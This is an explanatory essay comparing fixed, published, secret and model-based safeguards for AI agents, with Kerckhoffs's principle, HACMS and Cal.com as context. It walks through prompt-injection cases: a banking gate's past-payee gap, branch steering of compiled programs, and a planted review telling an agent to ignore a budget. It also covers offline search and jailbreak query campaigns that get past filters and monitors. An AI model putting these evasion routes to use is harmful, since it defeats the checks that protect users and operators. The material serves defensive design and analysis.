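# Fixed AI Safeguards and Attackers Who Can Search Them Offline

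## What a fixed safeguard is and how it can be searched offline

An AI safeguard is a part of a system that limits a model's inputs, outputs or actions. A fixed safeguard is a rule set, filter or program that stays the same from one use to the next. Fixed safeguards run fast, cost little and give engineers something definite to test. But anyone who obtains a copy can test inputs against it in private for as long as they like, and try the real system only after finding an input that works. This is an old problem in computer security, and researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would publish the safeguard and prove that it withstands attack, while others would keep it secret, keep changing it, or have a language model judge actions while the system runs.

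A banking assistant, for example, uses a language model that reads a customer's bills and messages and calls tools, which are functions in other software that send money or change a password. The assistant is exposed to prompt injection, in which text planted in what the model reads makes it follow the attacker instead of the user. A bill might contain an instruction to pay a stranger. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) puts a gate between the model and its tools that checks each call against three rules. Money may go only to a recipient whom the customer has named in the conversation or who already appears in the account's history. A new password must come from the customer. The gate also blocks any change that the customer's own messages don't ask for. It takes its facts from tool results and those messages, never from the model's claims, so an injected "the customer has approved this" has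 no effect. A language model drafted the rules beforehand from a written policy, but no model takes part in the gate's decisions, which take microseconds.

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of injection attacks. The attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal, was 46.5% without the gate and zero with it. In 183 test cases the model still issued a call carrying the attacker's account or password, and the gate blocked all of those calls.

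Yet the rules have a gap. They allow any payment to someone already in the account's history, no matter who asked for it. In 8 of 288 test cases the model sent an injected payment to such a person, and a second model did so in 11 of 140. An outsider could find this gap only by trial. They would have to plant text, wait for some customer's assistant to read it, and watch for a payment that usually never comes, while the bank's logs record each refusal. An attacker who had the three rules on paper could spot the gap within a minute. With a running copy, they could also test thousands of tool calls offline and then try to trigger only one that passes.

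### Four properties

People often call a gate like this "static" or "deterministic" and mean several things at once. Four properties matter here, and a safeguard can have any of them without the others.

A safeguard is fixed if it does not change between one use and the next, but how long it stays fixed varies. The banking rules last until the bank changes its policy. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model turns each user request into a Python program before anything touches the live website. Content from the site can then fill in values or select among the program's existing branches, but it cannot add an operation. The program is fixed for only one task, and the next request gets a new one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) compared plans that a model wrote for the same task and found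 an average similarity of 0.39 for simple tool use and 0.04 for operating a computer through its screen, where 1 means identical. A stolen copy of one such plan may therefore be a poor guide to the next. *Compiled AI* (2026) describes business workflows in which a model writes the code once and the same code handles every later transaction, which makes that code a longer-lived target.

A deterministic safeguard gives the same output whenever the input and the state are the same. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines its gates as functions from the tool's name, its arguments and the current database to "allow" or "reject". Because the decision depends on the database, an attacker with a perfect copy of the banking gate but without the customer's transaction history still does not know which payees will pass. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness",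 and a wrong rule will repeat its mistake until someone repairs it. During development, Yu and colleagues found that one compiled rule for a telephone company refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had completed their task.

A safeguard is readable if a person can work out its behavior by looking at it. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate an agent's instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules, partly so that security engineers can audit the result. A trained classifier, a neural network that labels text as safe or unsafe, isn't readable, because even someone who has every number in it must run it to learn what it lets through.

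The last property is how available the safeguard is to the attacker, which the owner partly controls. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) withholds its production prompt, citing security risks. Yu and colleagues published every rule but not the code that decides whether a rule's condition holds, so an outsider can read their gate but not run it. Owners can also lose control of copies, as Anthropic did when the source code of its coding tool Claude Code leaked. Availability also comes in degrees, since *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that outsiders can train a fairly accurate imitation of a filter from its answers alone.

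| Design | Fixed? | Deterministic? | Readable? | Available to an attacker? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rules | Until someone edits them | Yes, for the same input and state | Yes | After publication or a leak, or if the product ships with them |
| Compiled program | For one task, or until the next compilation | Yes, except where it calls a model | Mostly | Same as for rules; sometimes an attacker can predict it |
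| Frozen classifier | Until retraining | Usually | No | Yes with open weights; only by imitation behind a web service |
| Sampled language model | If the operator pins the version | No | No | Same as for a classifier |

Classifier filters are in serious use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes filters that Anthropic built for production, including one that it fine-tuned from its Claude Haiku 4.5 model.

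The bottom row of the table depends on a setting. A language model normally samples, meaning it draws each next word at random from a set of likely ones. An operator can turn sampling off and keep the weights, the numbers that make up the model, fixed. The model then becomes a fixed target too, and an attacker with the same weights can search it much as they would search a rule set. Its outputs may still not match perfectly from run to run. Yu and colleagues found that their model's output varied even with sampling off, and took a majority vote over five runs. Still, including a model in a design does not by itself prevent offline search.

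### What the attacker no longer has to worry about

The distinction between online and offline attacks comes from work on passwords. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets rules for logging in to government services, and its *Glossary* defines an offline attack as one in which the attacker obtains data and analyzes it "in a system of their own choosing." In an online guessing attack, the attacker has to try each guess at the real login, where the defender can count the attempts. NIST tells services to disable a password or code device after at most 100 consecutive failures, which gives someone guessing a six-digit code about one chance in 10,000. That limit doesn't apply to someone who has stolen the password file, and NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* notes that a password needs to be considerably longer to withstand an offline attack.

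The same contrast holds for AI safeguards. Online probing means testing inputs on the live system, where the defender can cap, log and block them. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that beat the filters guarding an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model against biological misuse. The search took about 660,000 queries in one case and 800,000 in the other, and cost only $330 and $210 respectively. But it set off a great many flags, and the team worked on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The team expects that the companies would probably have stepped in on ordinary accounts. Spreading the work over many sessions may not hide it. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions.

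When an attacker searches offline on a private copy, nobody counts or logs the queries, and there is no account to ban. Offline search also removes doubt, which may help the attacker just as much. Someone probing a live system learns little from each try, often one bit, and in a prompt injection may not even see the refusal. With a matching copy, the attacker knows that an input passes before using it, and can save it for when it would be most useful.

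A copy also lets an attacker adapt an attack with little effort. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack to suit the defense instead of reusing a standard set of old tricks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses, with success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

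However, offline search can only find weaknesses that exist. It will fail if every route to the attacker's goal is closed, however many attempts the attacker makes. This is why some security engineers accept Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a small key is known.

### When "exhaustive" is the right word

An attacker searching offline cannot try every possible input to a safeguard that reads free text, though descriptions of offline search often call it exhaustive. A message of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10^94 forms, too many for any computer to list. Nasr and colleagues add that small changes of wording can shift a model's behavior in large and unpredictable ways, so testing one message gives little certainty about similar ones. The attacker instead runs a guided search,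 which can find a weakness but cannot show that there are none. The same limit applies to a defender who runs the same search.

Some safeguards are small enough to search completely. The banking gate asks three yes-or-no questions and guards five tools that change something, which makes at most 40 combinations. Anyone can list them all and mark which ones pass. Each combination stands for an endless number of actual calls, so the list fully covers the rules, but it does not cover the code that answers the questions. That code counts a change other than a payment as "requested" if, for instance, the customer's messages contain a verb such as "update", so the gate's decisions still depend on free text.

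Compiled programs fall in between, depending on how often they branch. Foerster and colleagues counted an average of 3.7 branches in plans for simple tool use and 39.7 in their plans for operating a computer. Four two-way branches in a row allow 16 paths, which a person could check in an afternoon. Forty in a row allow about a trillion, but forty nested inside one another allow only 41. Real plans lie somewhere between these two cases.

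The number of paths matters because an attacker can exploit the ones a program already contains. Foerster and colleagues gave the name "branch steering" to attacks that use data to send a fixed program down a harmful path it already contains. For example, an attacker might disguise a malicious advertisement as the cookie notice the program expects to dismiss. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) defines the attack as one that introduces no new instructions. Someone with the program and a short list of its paths can see in advance which ones are worth steering toward.

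### The odds with and without a copy

A little arithmetic shows how much a copy could be worth. Suppose that each live try succeeds with probability *p*, and that the defender detects each failed try with probability *q* and then shuts the attacker out for good. A success ends the contest, and so does a detected failure. An undetected failure just leads to another try, so it drops out of the calculation. The chance that the attacker wins before the defender notices is

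*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

Suppose an outsider succeeds once in a hundred tries, and the defender catches one failure in twenty. The outsider's chance of winning is 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 17%. For an attacker who has found a working input on an exact copy of a deterministic safeguard, *p* is close to 1 and the chance of winning approaches 100%. If the live system makes random choices or differs a little from the copy, the best input found offline might work on only 30% of live tries, but that attacker still wins about 90% of the time. The right-hand column below shows the same attackers against a much more watchful defender.

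| Chance of success per live try | Attacker wins first, *q* = 5% | Attacker wins first, *q* = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (online probing) | 17% | 2% |
| 30% (offline input that works sometimes) | 90% | 46% |
| 100% (offline input, exact copy) | 100% | 100% |

Better detection helps a lot against attackers who have to probe, but it doesn't help against one who never fails. In the middle row, it roughly halves the attacker's chance of success, so combining a less reliable copy with monitoring for failures works better than either measure alone.

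The model assumes that tries are independent and that *p* and *q* are constant. In practice, an attacker learns from failures, which raises *p*, and a monitor that combines evidence across sessions raises *q*. A banned attacker may also return under another name. The bottom row also assumes that a working input exists and that the copy matches the live system in version and state. A moving-target defense keeps changing to prevent that match.

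If nobody detects the attempts, the attacker only needs time to make enough of them. If each try independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 1%, that is 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300.

Measured attack success rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.1% on a single try and 20.0% within 15, where the formula predicts about 38%. For an older model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* lists 4.7% on one try, 33.6% within ten, and 63% within 100, where the formula predicts 38% within ten and 99% within 100. This is probably because test cases differ in difficulty. Attacks succeed on the easy cases in fewer tries than on the hard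 ones, and averaging over such a mixture always gives a lower curve than the formula.

So a single published value of *p* can mislead in either direction. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 tries in a restricted coding environment, but on a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single tries succeeded and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th try. Attacks succeed much less often against newer models. On a benchmark discussed by Schneier on Security, they succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 tries in 2.0% of cases, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on it across 129 browser scenarios.

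## The case for safeguards that stay secure when published

An attacker with an exact copy of a safeguard can beat it every time only if some input gets past it. Some security engineers therefore try to build safeguards that no input can get past, or that also require something an attacker can't get by copying them. If they succeed, it doesn't matter who has a copy. The idea comes from military ciphers.

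### Ciphers and their keys

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use. The second, which became famous, is that the system must not need secrecy and the army must be able to lose it to the enemy without harm. By "the system" he meant the tables, code dictionaries and devices used to apply a cipher, and he expressly excluded the key. The third requirement is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

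Kerckhoffs's reason was that too many people have to hold the system for it to stay secret. If every officer carries a code dictionary, each battle may put a copy in enemy hands, even when nobody turns traitor. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help retake Mequinenza and Lerida. A lost key is easier to replace than a lost dictionary, because the army only has to agree on a new word instead of writing another dictionary and getting it to everyone.

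Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought that a cipher need only hold for three or four hours, because orders in the field soon go out of date. Kerckhoffs replied that an enemy who has broken one message can at once read every later message in the same key. Offline search is useful against a fixed safeguard for much the same reason, since the attacker does the work once and can use the result until the safeguard changes. Kerckhoffs did not expect frequent key changes to solve the problem. He wrote that the ability to change keys is essential, but that it would be a mistake to count on it in the upheavals of a long campaign.

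In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used." He called this assumption pessimistic and hence safe, but realistic in the long run, because designers must expect someone to discover their system. He also gave a way to measure how much security a secret design adds. If the enemy doesn't know which of three types of cipher is in use, the type counts as part of the key. That triples the number of possibilities, which adds less than two bits to the key, while a modern key has 128 or more. A more unusual design would add more, but its owner can't generate a new one at random after a leak.

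In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to software and called it "open design". They argued that a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and skeptical users can check it for themselves. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

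An owner can follow Kerckhoffs's principle without publishing a safeguard, by designing it as though the enemy had it and still keeping the code private as an extra obstacle. But Kerckhoffs himself wanted military schools to teach the army's method openly, even if neighboring countries copied it, because officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer blunders in using them.

### What plays the part of the key?

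Most AI filters and rule sets have nothing like a cipher key, which changes how the principle applies to them. Shannon concluded that a cipher with only one possible key "has no secrecy", since the enemy knows everything the recipient knows. A published filter that treats everyone's input alike is in a similar position.

A filter only has to refuse harmful inputs, and it can do that without hiding anything if it has no gaps. Let *P* be the set of inputs that the safeguard lets through and *H* the set of inputs that do harm. Without a key, the safeguard is secure against someone with a copy only if *P* and *H* have no members in common, and even a small overlap makes it insecure.

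Suppose an attacker can run a million tests a second on a private copy. Trying every 128-bit key at that speed would take about 10^25 years. If instead one input in a billion is harmful and gets through, the attacker can expect to hit one in about 17 minutes by testing inputs at random, and a guided search would be faster. The owner of a cipher can also double an attacker's work by adding one binary digit to the key, whereas the owner of a filter has no comparable way to make its gaps rarer. (A large number of keys is no guarantee either. A cipher that merely swaps letters has about 4 × 10^26 of them, and Shannon calculated that some 30 letters of intercepted text are usually enough to settle the message.)

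Some AI safeguards do have something that works like a key. The banking gate described earlier allows a payment if the customer has named the recipient. An outsider who has read the gate's rules still can't write the customer's messages without logging in as the customer. Operating systems have long used a more general device that Saltzer and Schroeder call a capability, an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may use a particular object. A login or a ticket has the properties Kerckhoffs wanted in a key: it is small, an attacker can't work it out from the design, and the owner can cancel it.

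This suggests that a gate is safe to publish if every harmful action requires something that only a legitimate user can supply. The banking gate meets this condition except for payments to past payees, which need nothing from the customer.

Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think that people who quote Kerckhoffs often forget his demand for a replaceable key. That demand matters for AI safeguards too, because the owner of a leaked filter has no key to change and must replace the whole filter, whereas a bank can respond to a leak by cancelling its customers' logins within minutes. Having a safeguard make a random choice at each use is one attempt to give filters such a key.

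### Recognizing bad content and limiting what it can do

Engineers can prove that *P* and *H* don't overlap only if they can define *H*. Nobody knows how to define it for safeguards that have to recognize bad content. A filter against questions about weapons, or a detector of planted instructions, has to sort an endless variety of text by meaning. People can train a classifier on labeled examples and measure how often it errs on other examples, but they can't define the set of harmful texts precisely enough for a proof.

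Other safeguards limit what a system can do, regardless of the content it processes. For example, a rule might forbid payments to any account that the customer hasn't named. Software can enforce this rule by comparing the recipient field in a tool call with a list of allowed accounts. The rule holds for an injection in any language or disguise because the check never reads the injection. Kerckhoffs's principle suits this kind of safeguard much better.

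Limits only help where the harm is an action that software can describe. If a chatbot explains how to make a dangerous pathogen, the text is the harm, and a person or program has to judge what it means. Many limits also include a step that has to recognize something, such as the banking gate's search for verbs like "update", and an attacker with a copy would naturally start there.

### Agents that commit to a program first

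A design called compile-and-execute, which Chow and colleagues' web agent follows, applies this view to AI agents that use websites. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it should be the default for such agents. Web agents usually work in a loop, in which the model looks at a page, chooses an action, looks at the result and chooses again. A planted instruction then reaches the model just when it is deciding what to do. Piet and colleagues doubt that training can fix this, and cite the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues among their reasons. Their alternative has five steps:

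1. Engineers build a trusted interface for a website, once per site. It is a list of functions, such as "search the catalog" or "add to cart", with documented inputs, outputs and effects.
2. When a user makes a request, a model reads the request and the interface's documentation and writes a program. It can revise the program many times and test it on made-up data, but it sees nothing from the live site.
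3. The system freezes the program, including every call it can make and every condition it checks.
4. An interpreter runs the program. Text from the site can affect values and branches but never becomes code.
5. Where a step needs reading comprehension, such as judging whether a review is negative, the program calls a model that has no tools. This model can only return a value of a type that the program specifies, such as true or false.

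A user might ask an agent to put the best noise-canceling headphones under $200 in their cart. If a review of a $2,000 pair contains an instruction to ignore the budget and buy that pair, an agent working in a loop might obey it. The compiled program compares prices as numbers, and no model reads the review while the program runs. An attacker who has the program and the interface's documentation knows exactly which calls are possible but can't add a call to the program.

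The attacker may be able to influence the calls already in the program. If the program approves a code change whenever a model judges it valid, text hidden in the change might fool the model, and the program will then approve the change. Piet and colleagues compare this to tampering with a program's data rather than running one's own code. The damage is limited to what the program can already do, but for some requests that is still a lot. In one of their examples, an agent is told to delete negative reviews, and a wrong judgment makes it delete the wrong review. Foerster and colleagues' branch steering also works within the program's limits.

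The design also makes security depend on the interface. If engineers have a model write the interface after browsing the live site, a comment planted there could corrupt it. A function labeled as fetching reviews might also send data to an attacker in every later task that used it. Piet and colleagues therefore want people to write the interface by hand or validate it before use, and they consider validation across many changing sites an open problem.

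To find out how much of the web the design could cover, six annotators labeled the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark with six simulated websites that include a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. For each task, they considered whether someone could write a complete program from the request and the interface alone. One person labeled each site's tasks, and the whole group then discussed the labels until they agreed. They judged that all 860 tasks allow such a program. For 699 of them, or 81%, the program could be purely static, with no model running during the task. The other 161 need a model for reading or judgment. The static share was 91% on the code-hosting site, but only 2 of the 23 Wikipedia tasks qualified, because most of those involve finding a fact in an article.

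These numbers measure compatibility. Nobody ran an agent on the tasks, and the annotators assumed that each site had a complete and trustworthy interface. Real interfaces fall well short of that. For example, the forum's own interface has 16 functions, enough for 33% of its 129 tasks. The numbers also depend on the benchmark. WebArena has no tasks like "read my emails and complete all the action items inside them", which an office assistant might get every day. Piet and colleagues say no program written in advance can handle this request, since the actions depend on what the emails say.

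A frozen program is also more likely to fail because of an innocent mistake. If the user types "furnture", the program may search for exactly that, find nothing and stop, while an agent working in a loop would correct the spelling. Switching to the loop whenever a program fails would let planted text reach the deciding model again, so an attacker could try to make the program fail. Piet and colleagues suggest stopping with an error message, recompiling without any content from the site, or asking the user before switching to a loop with fewer privileges.

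The 81% figure helps in judging what an agent's owner could safely publish. Those tasks run as static programs with no model reading the site, so an attacker with a copy can't use text to manipulate one. The attacker can only change whatever prices, ratings and other values they control on the site. In the remaining 19%, the attacker can also take a private copy of the reading model and search for wording that misleads it. That model is a recognizer and has all the weaknesses of one, though the program around it limits what a mistake can do.

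### A test with the attackers on the inside

The best evidence that a fully disclosed system can withstand skilled attackers comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program that the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran between 2012 and 2017. Its researchers rebuilt the software of a hobby quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. They used formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software has certain properties. A "Red Team" of professional attackers then tried to break in.

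*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a threat model like Shannon's, in which attackers know the design process, the architecture and all the source code. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, who built the new software, add in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the Red Team also had the compiled programs and the results of the builders' analyses. The team had six weeks for each of its early assessments, and its position became stronger as the program went on.

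| Stage | What the attackers had | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original software | Source code and documents | They took over the quadcopter in flight, and compromised the helicopter within an hour |
| Phase 1 | The same, for wireless attacks on the rebuilt quadcopter | They did not get in |
| Phase 2 | Also administrator rights on the part of the onboard computer that ran the camera software | They destroyed the camera software, but could not leave that part or disturb the flight |
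| Phase 3 | A malicious USB device and tampered camera software aboard the helicopter | Both attacks failed |

DARPA (2025) reports that the team also attacked Little Bird in flight with two test pilots aboard, and failed. When DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to try to hack the quadcopter in August 2021, none succeeded, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Showcases Hacker Proof Software at 2021 DEF CON*.

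For the quadcopter, the researchers proved that the software is memory safe, which rules out a large family of attacks that corrupt memory, and that it drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. This second property is a limit in the sense used above. Cofer and colleagues decided that an authorized user may order anything, even a crash, so the software checks only whether a command is well formed and authorized. The attackers did not have the credentials, which are a key in Kerckhoffs's own sense.

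The Phase 2 result may be the most relevant to AI. The researchers assumed that an attacker would completely control the camera software. Instead of trying to verify it, they relied on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof that it keeps programs apart. Engineers can't verify a large language model, but they can treat it like the camera software and verify the software that isolates it. That isolating software has to be small because proofs take so much work. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and that its proof runs to about 480,000 lines and took 11 person-years.

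The proofs also left a good deal out. The program assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Nobody can stop an enemy from jamming a radio link, so the proofs don't cover commands that never arrive. Cofer and colleagues concede that there is no straightforward remedy if an attacker takes over an authorized user's identity. Little Bird's flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system, on the grounds that the verified computer in front of it isolated it from the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified.

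People involved in HACMS have described its results differently. In Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), Cofer said the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". In the Red Team's final report, *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), Draper Laboratory praises an "unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end of the program. The two accounts may be compatible. Cofer and colleagues later claimed only that the Red Team found nothing exploitable in the re-engineered parts of the two aircraft, whereas Draper Laboratory was summarizing results for every vehicle in the program. It left the details to separate assessments and notes that some of the flaws found early on were ruled out of scope. Draper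 Laboratory's account is the safer one to rely on for what HACMS achieved.

### What the specification forgot

The main objection to this view is that a proof covers only the properties in its specification. For example, Draper Laboratory mentions a replay attack that testers found by hand in the new HACMS software. In a replay attack, someone records a genuine command and sends it again later. The recording is well formed and carries valid credentials, so a proof that the aircraft rejects malformed and unauthenticated messages doesn't necessarily rule it out. Once people had thought of the attack, an automated checker could find it too.

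Assumptions can fail in the same way. Fisher and colleagues discuss CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) with a machine-checked proof of correctness. A research group that ran random tests on C compilers reported 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a front end that the proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware. About six processor-years of testing found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which the proof did cover. Every other compiler tested had bugs in those stages.

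This is a serious problem for AI safeguards because people write the policies in ordinary language and forget cases. A flawless proof that the banking gate enforces its three rules would not stop payments to past payees, since the rules allow them. A verified policy compiler, which turns a written policy into rules and proves that they match, would copy any such gap from the policy into the rules.

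Supporters of open design can reply that some specifications are much easier to get right than others. Fisher and colleagues point out that the correctness of a compiler can be stated in one sentence (the output must behave as the source code specifies), while that of an operating-system core cannot. "The agent makes no call that is missing from its program" is as short as the compiler's specification, and it is hard to see what it could leave out. There is no similarly short and complete way to specify "The agent does what the user wanted." The case for publishing is therefore good for the first guarantee and poor for the second, even when one product offers both.

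The HACMS researchers gave friendly attackers everything at the end of each phase and fixed the flaws they found in the next, before anyone depended on the aircraft. A bank could test its rules the same way before the gate guards real accounts. If it waits until afterward, it can't ensure that the first person to study the rules carefully is friendly.

In its last phase, HACMS also gave both aircraft a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. The geofence doesn't require anyone to foresee the attack, and it works the same way whether the aircraft strays because of an intruder or an ordinary bug. A daily cap on total payments to all recipients would do something similar for the banking assistant, and would limit the loss from the past-payee gap even if nobody had noticed it. But this kind of limit needs a quantity that software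 can measure, such as position or money, and no one has found one for the harm in a paragraph of text.

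## The case for keeping the safeguard secret

A bank that can't prove its payment rules have no gaps has a reason to keep them secret. People who favor secrecy usually want it as an extra layer, not as a replacement for a good safeguard. An attacker without a copy of the rules has to work harder to find each gap and has to do much of that work on the live system, where the bank can watch and may repair the gap before the attacker finds it.

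The earlier example of the outsider and the bank gives an idea of the delay. The outsider needs 100 tries on average to succeed, while the bank, which catches one failure in twenty, needs about 20 failures to notice.

An owner can follow Kerckhoffs's principle, designing a safeguard to hold up even if attackers know how it works, and still benefit from keeping it secret. Security engineers often dismiss such secrecy as "security through obscurity", meaning protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system works. It is harder to judge whether the benefit outweighs the drawback that secrecy also keeps out friendly reviewers.

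### Cal.com closes its code

In April 2026 Cal.com, which makes software for booking meetings, stopped publishing its code after five years. Its chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, gave security as the only reason in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*. He wrote that breaking into an application used to take a skilled hacker and a lot of time, but now anyone can have an AI model systematically scan public code for flaws. He compared publishing the code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He conceded that closing it was "not a perfect solution" and said he hoped to reopen it one day.

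Pumfleet argued that Cal.com could not stay open and rely on scanning its own code, because each AI security product reports different flaws and no single one can establish that an application is secure. He gave another reason a month later, in a public discussion with the chief executive of Tailscale, a network-security company, whose blog has the transcript (apenwarr, 2026, *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*). Anthropic had given only selected organizations access to Mythos, its strongest model for finding flaws, and Cal.com wasn't among them. Pumfleet feared that someone else would soon release an equally strong model that any attacker could download.

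The company left a version called Cal.diy open, under a license that lets anyone use and change it. According to It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"*, Cal.diy handles personal scheduling but lacks team and organization features, single sign-on and automated workflows. Its documentation recommends it only for personal use. Pumfleet says the commercial code had already diverged from the public version, with major rewrites of the parts that log users in and handle their data. A flaw in Cal.diy may therefore not exist in the commercial product, although an attacker could check with little effort.

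### What the critics answered

Discourse (2026), a company that has published its forum software for 13 years, agreed that AI had made flaws much faster to find. It runs the same kind of scanner on its own code before each release. The scanner goes through hundreds of components one at a time, and an agent must demonstrate each suspected flaw with a test on a working copy of the software before it reaches the staff. One monthly release fixed 50 security issues from these scans. A full scan would cost about $2,000 at retail prices, or around $50 on a subscription.

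The tests partly answer Pumfleet's complaint about inconsistent scanners because they filter out false alarms, but they can't find what the scanner missed. Cal.com can also run the same scans on its closed code, while an attacker no longer can. Discourse's experience therefore shows that an open project can defend itself, but it doesn't show that openness makes a project safer, which would require outsiders to contribute something the owner can't.

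Outsiders do sometimes find flaws in public code. The developer of Vikunja, an open-source task manager, reports that an outside researcher found a flaw that had been in its public code for almost five years. The developer argues that nobody outside would have caught it in closed code. But the flaw also shows how long a problem in public code can go unnoticed. Pumfleet's example of the danger, a flaw in the BSD operating system, is more extreme. It's FOSS identifies it as a bug that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years when Mythos found it.

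Outsiders can also share the cost of finding flaws. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, discusses a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt cost about $12,500, and the models tested were still making progress when the budget ran out. Breunig concludes that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers do. Companies that depend on the same open library can pool that spending, as Willison (2026) also noted. Breunig adds that attackers will spend more too, because a flaw in a popular library is worth more to them.

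Pooling works best for code that many companies run. It helps much less with one bank's payment rules, which no other company has a reason to audit. If security now depends on who spends more, an owner can also gain an advantage by using secrecy to make each flaw more expensive for attackers to find.

Discourse also argues that closing the code hides less than people think, because a web application sends much of its code to the user's browser and AI tools can probe the rest from outside. This is true of any hosted service, including an AI agent. But those probes run against the live system, so closing the code still moves part of the search to where the owner can see it.

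Several critics suspected that Cal.com also had commercial motives. Discourse didn't accuse Cal.com of bad faith, but it called the security argument "a convenient frame" for pressures from competitors who copy open code, users who argue with decisions, and investors who ask why the company is giving its product away. It's FOSS wondered whether AI was "the catalyst or the perfect scapegoat". Most of the features missing from Cal.diy are ones businesses pay for, which fits a commercial motive but doesn't rule out a sincere worry about security. The critics have interests too. Discourse has built its business on open code, and Strix's *Open Source Isn't Dead* (2026) comes from a company that makes AI scanning agents and had been working with Cal.com in the preceding weeks. Whether secrecy protects customers doesn't depend on Cal.com's motives.

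### When openness helps both sides equally

In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, argued that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders by the same amount. He started from the way testing works. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, and the ones that remain get harder and harder to hit. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the rate at which a large program fails is roughly

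*K* / *t*

where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. If *K* is 1, a program with 10,000 hours of testing behind it fails about once in 10,000 hours, and an attacker needs about that long to find a flaw.

Suppose hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If this affected only attackers, they would find flaws at the lower rate of *K* / (λ*t*). But if friendly testers also have to work without the source, their *t* hours of testing are only as effective as *t*/λ hours with it. The program is then left with just enough extra bugs to cancel the attackers' extra difficulty, and the rate returns to *K* / *t*.

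An owner who hides the source can still use it to look for flaws. Anderson argued that a commercial product may have dozens of testers on staff and tens of thousands outside, so the outsiders' work soon outweighs what the staff did with better access. That was reasonable for desktop software in 2002, but it fits less well where an owner can run AI scanners for days and few outsiders are looking.

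A small extension of Anderson's formula shows how much outside help an open safeguard needs. Suppose the owner tests for *a* hours with the source, and friendly outsiders test for *b* hours without it. Attackers then find flaws at the rate

*K* / (λ*a* + *b*)

If the owner publishes the source and outsiders respond with *c* hours of testing, the rate becomes

*K* / (*a* + *c*)

Publishing gives the lower rate only if *c* is greater than (λ − 1)*a* + *b*. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. If λ is 5 and there is no outside testing of the closed version, publishing gives the lower rate only if friendly outsiders do more than four times as much testing as the owner.

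A widely used encryption library might well attract that much attention, but a single bank's rules almost certainly won't. The rule engine, the software that evaluates those rules, might, since many banks could use the same one. A bank could reasonably choose a public rule engine and keep its own rules private.

The result depends heavily on λ. If AI tools become nearly as good at finding flaws without the source as with it, λ falls toward 1 and even a little outside help justifies publishing. For a hosted safeguard, λ is probably still well above 1, because the attacker lacks even the compiled program and has to work through the live system.

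### Where the ideal conditions fail

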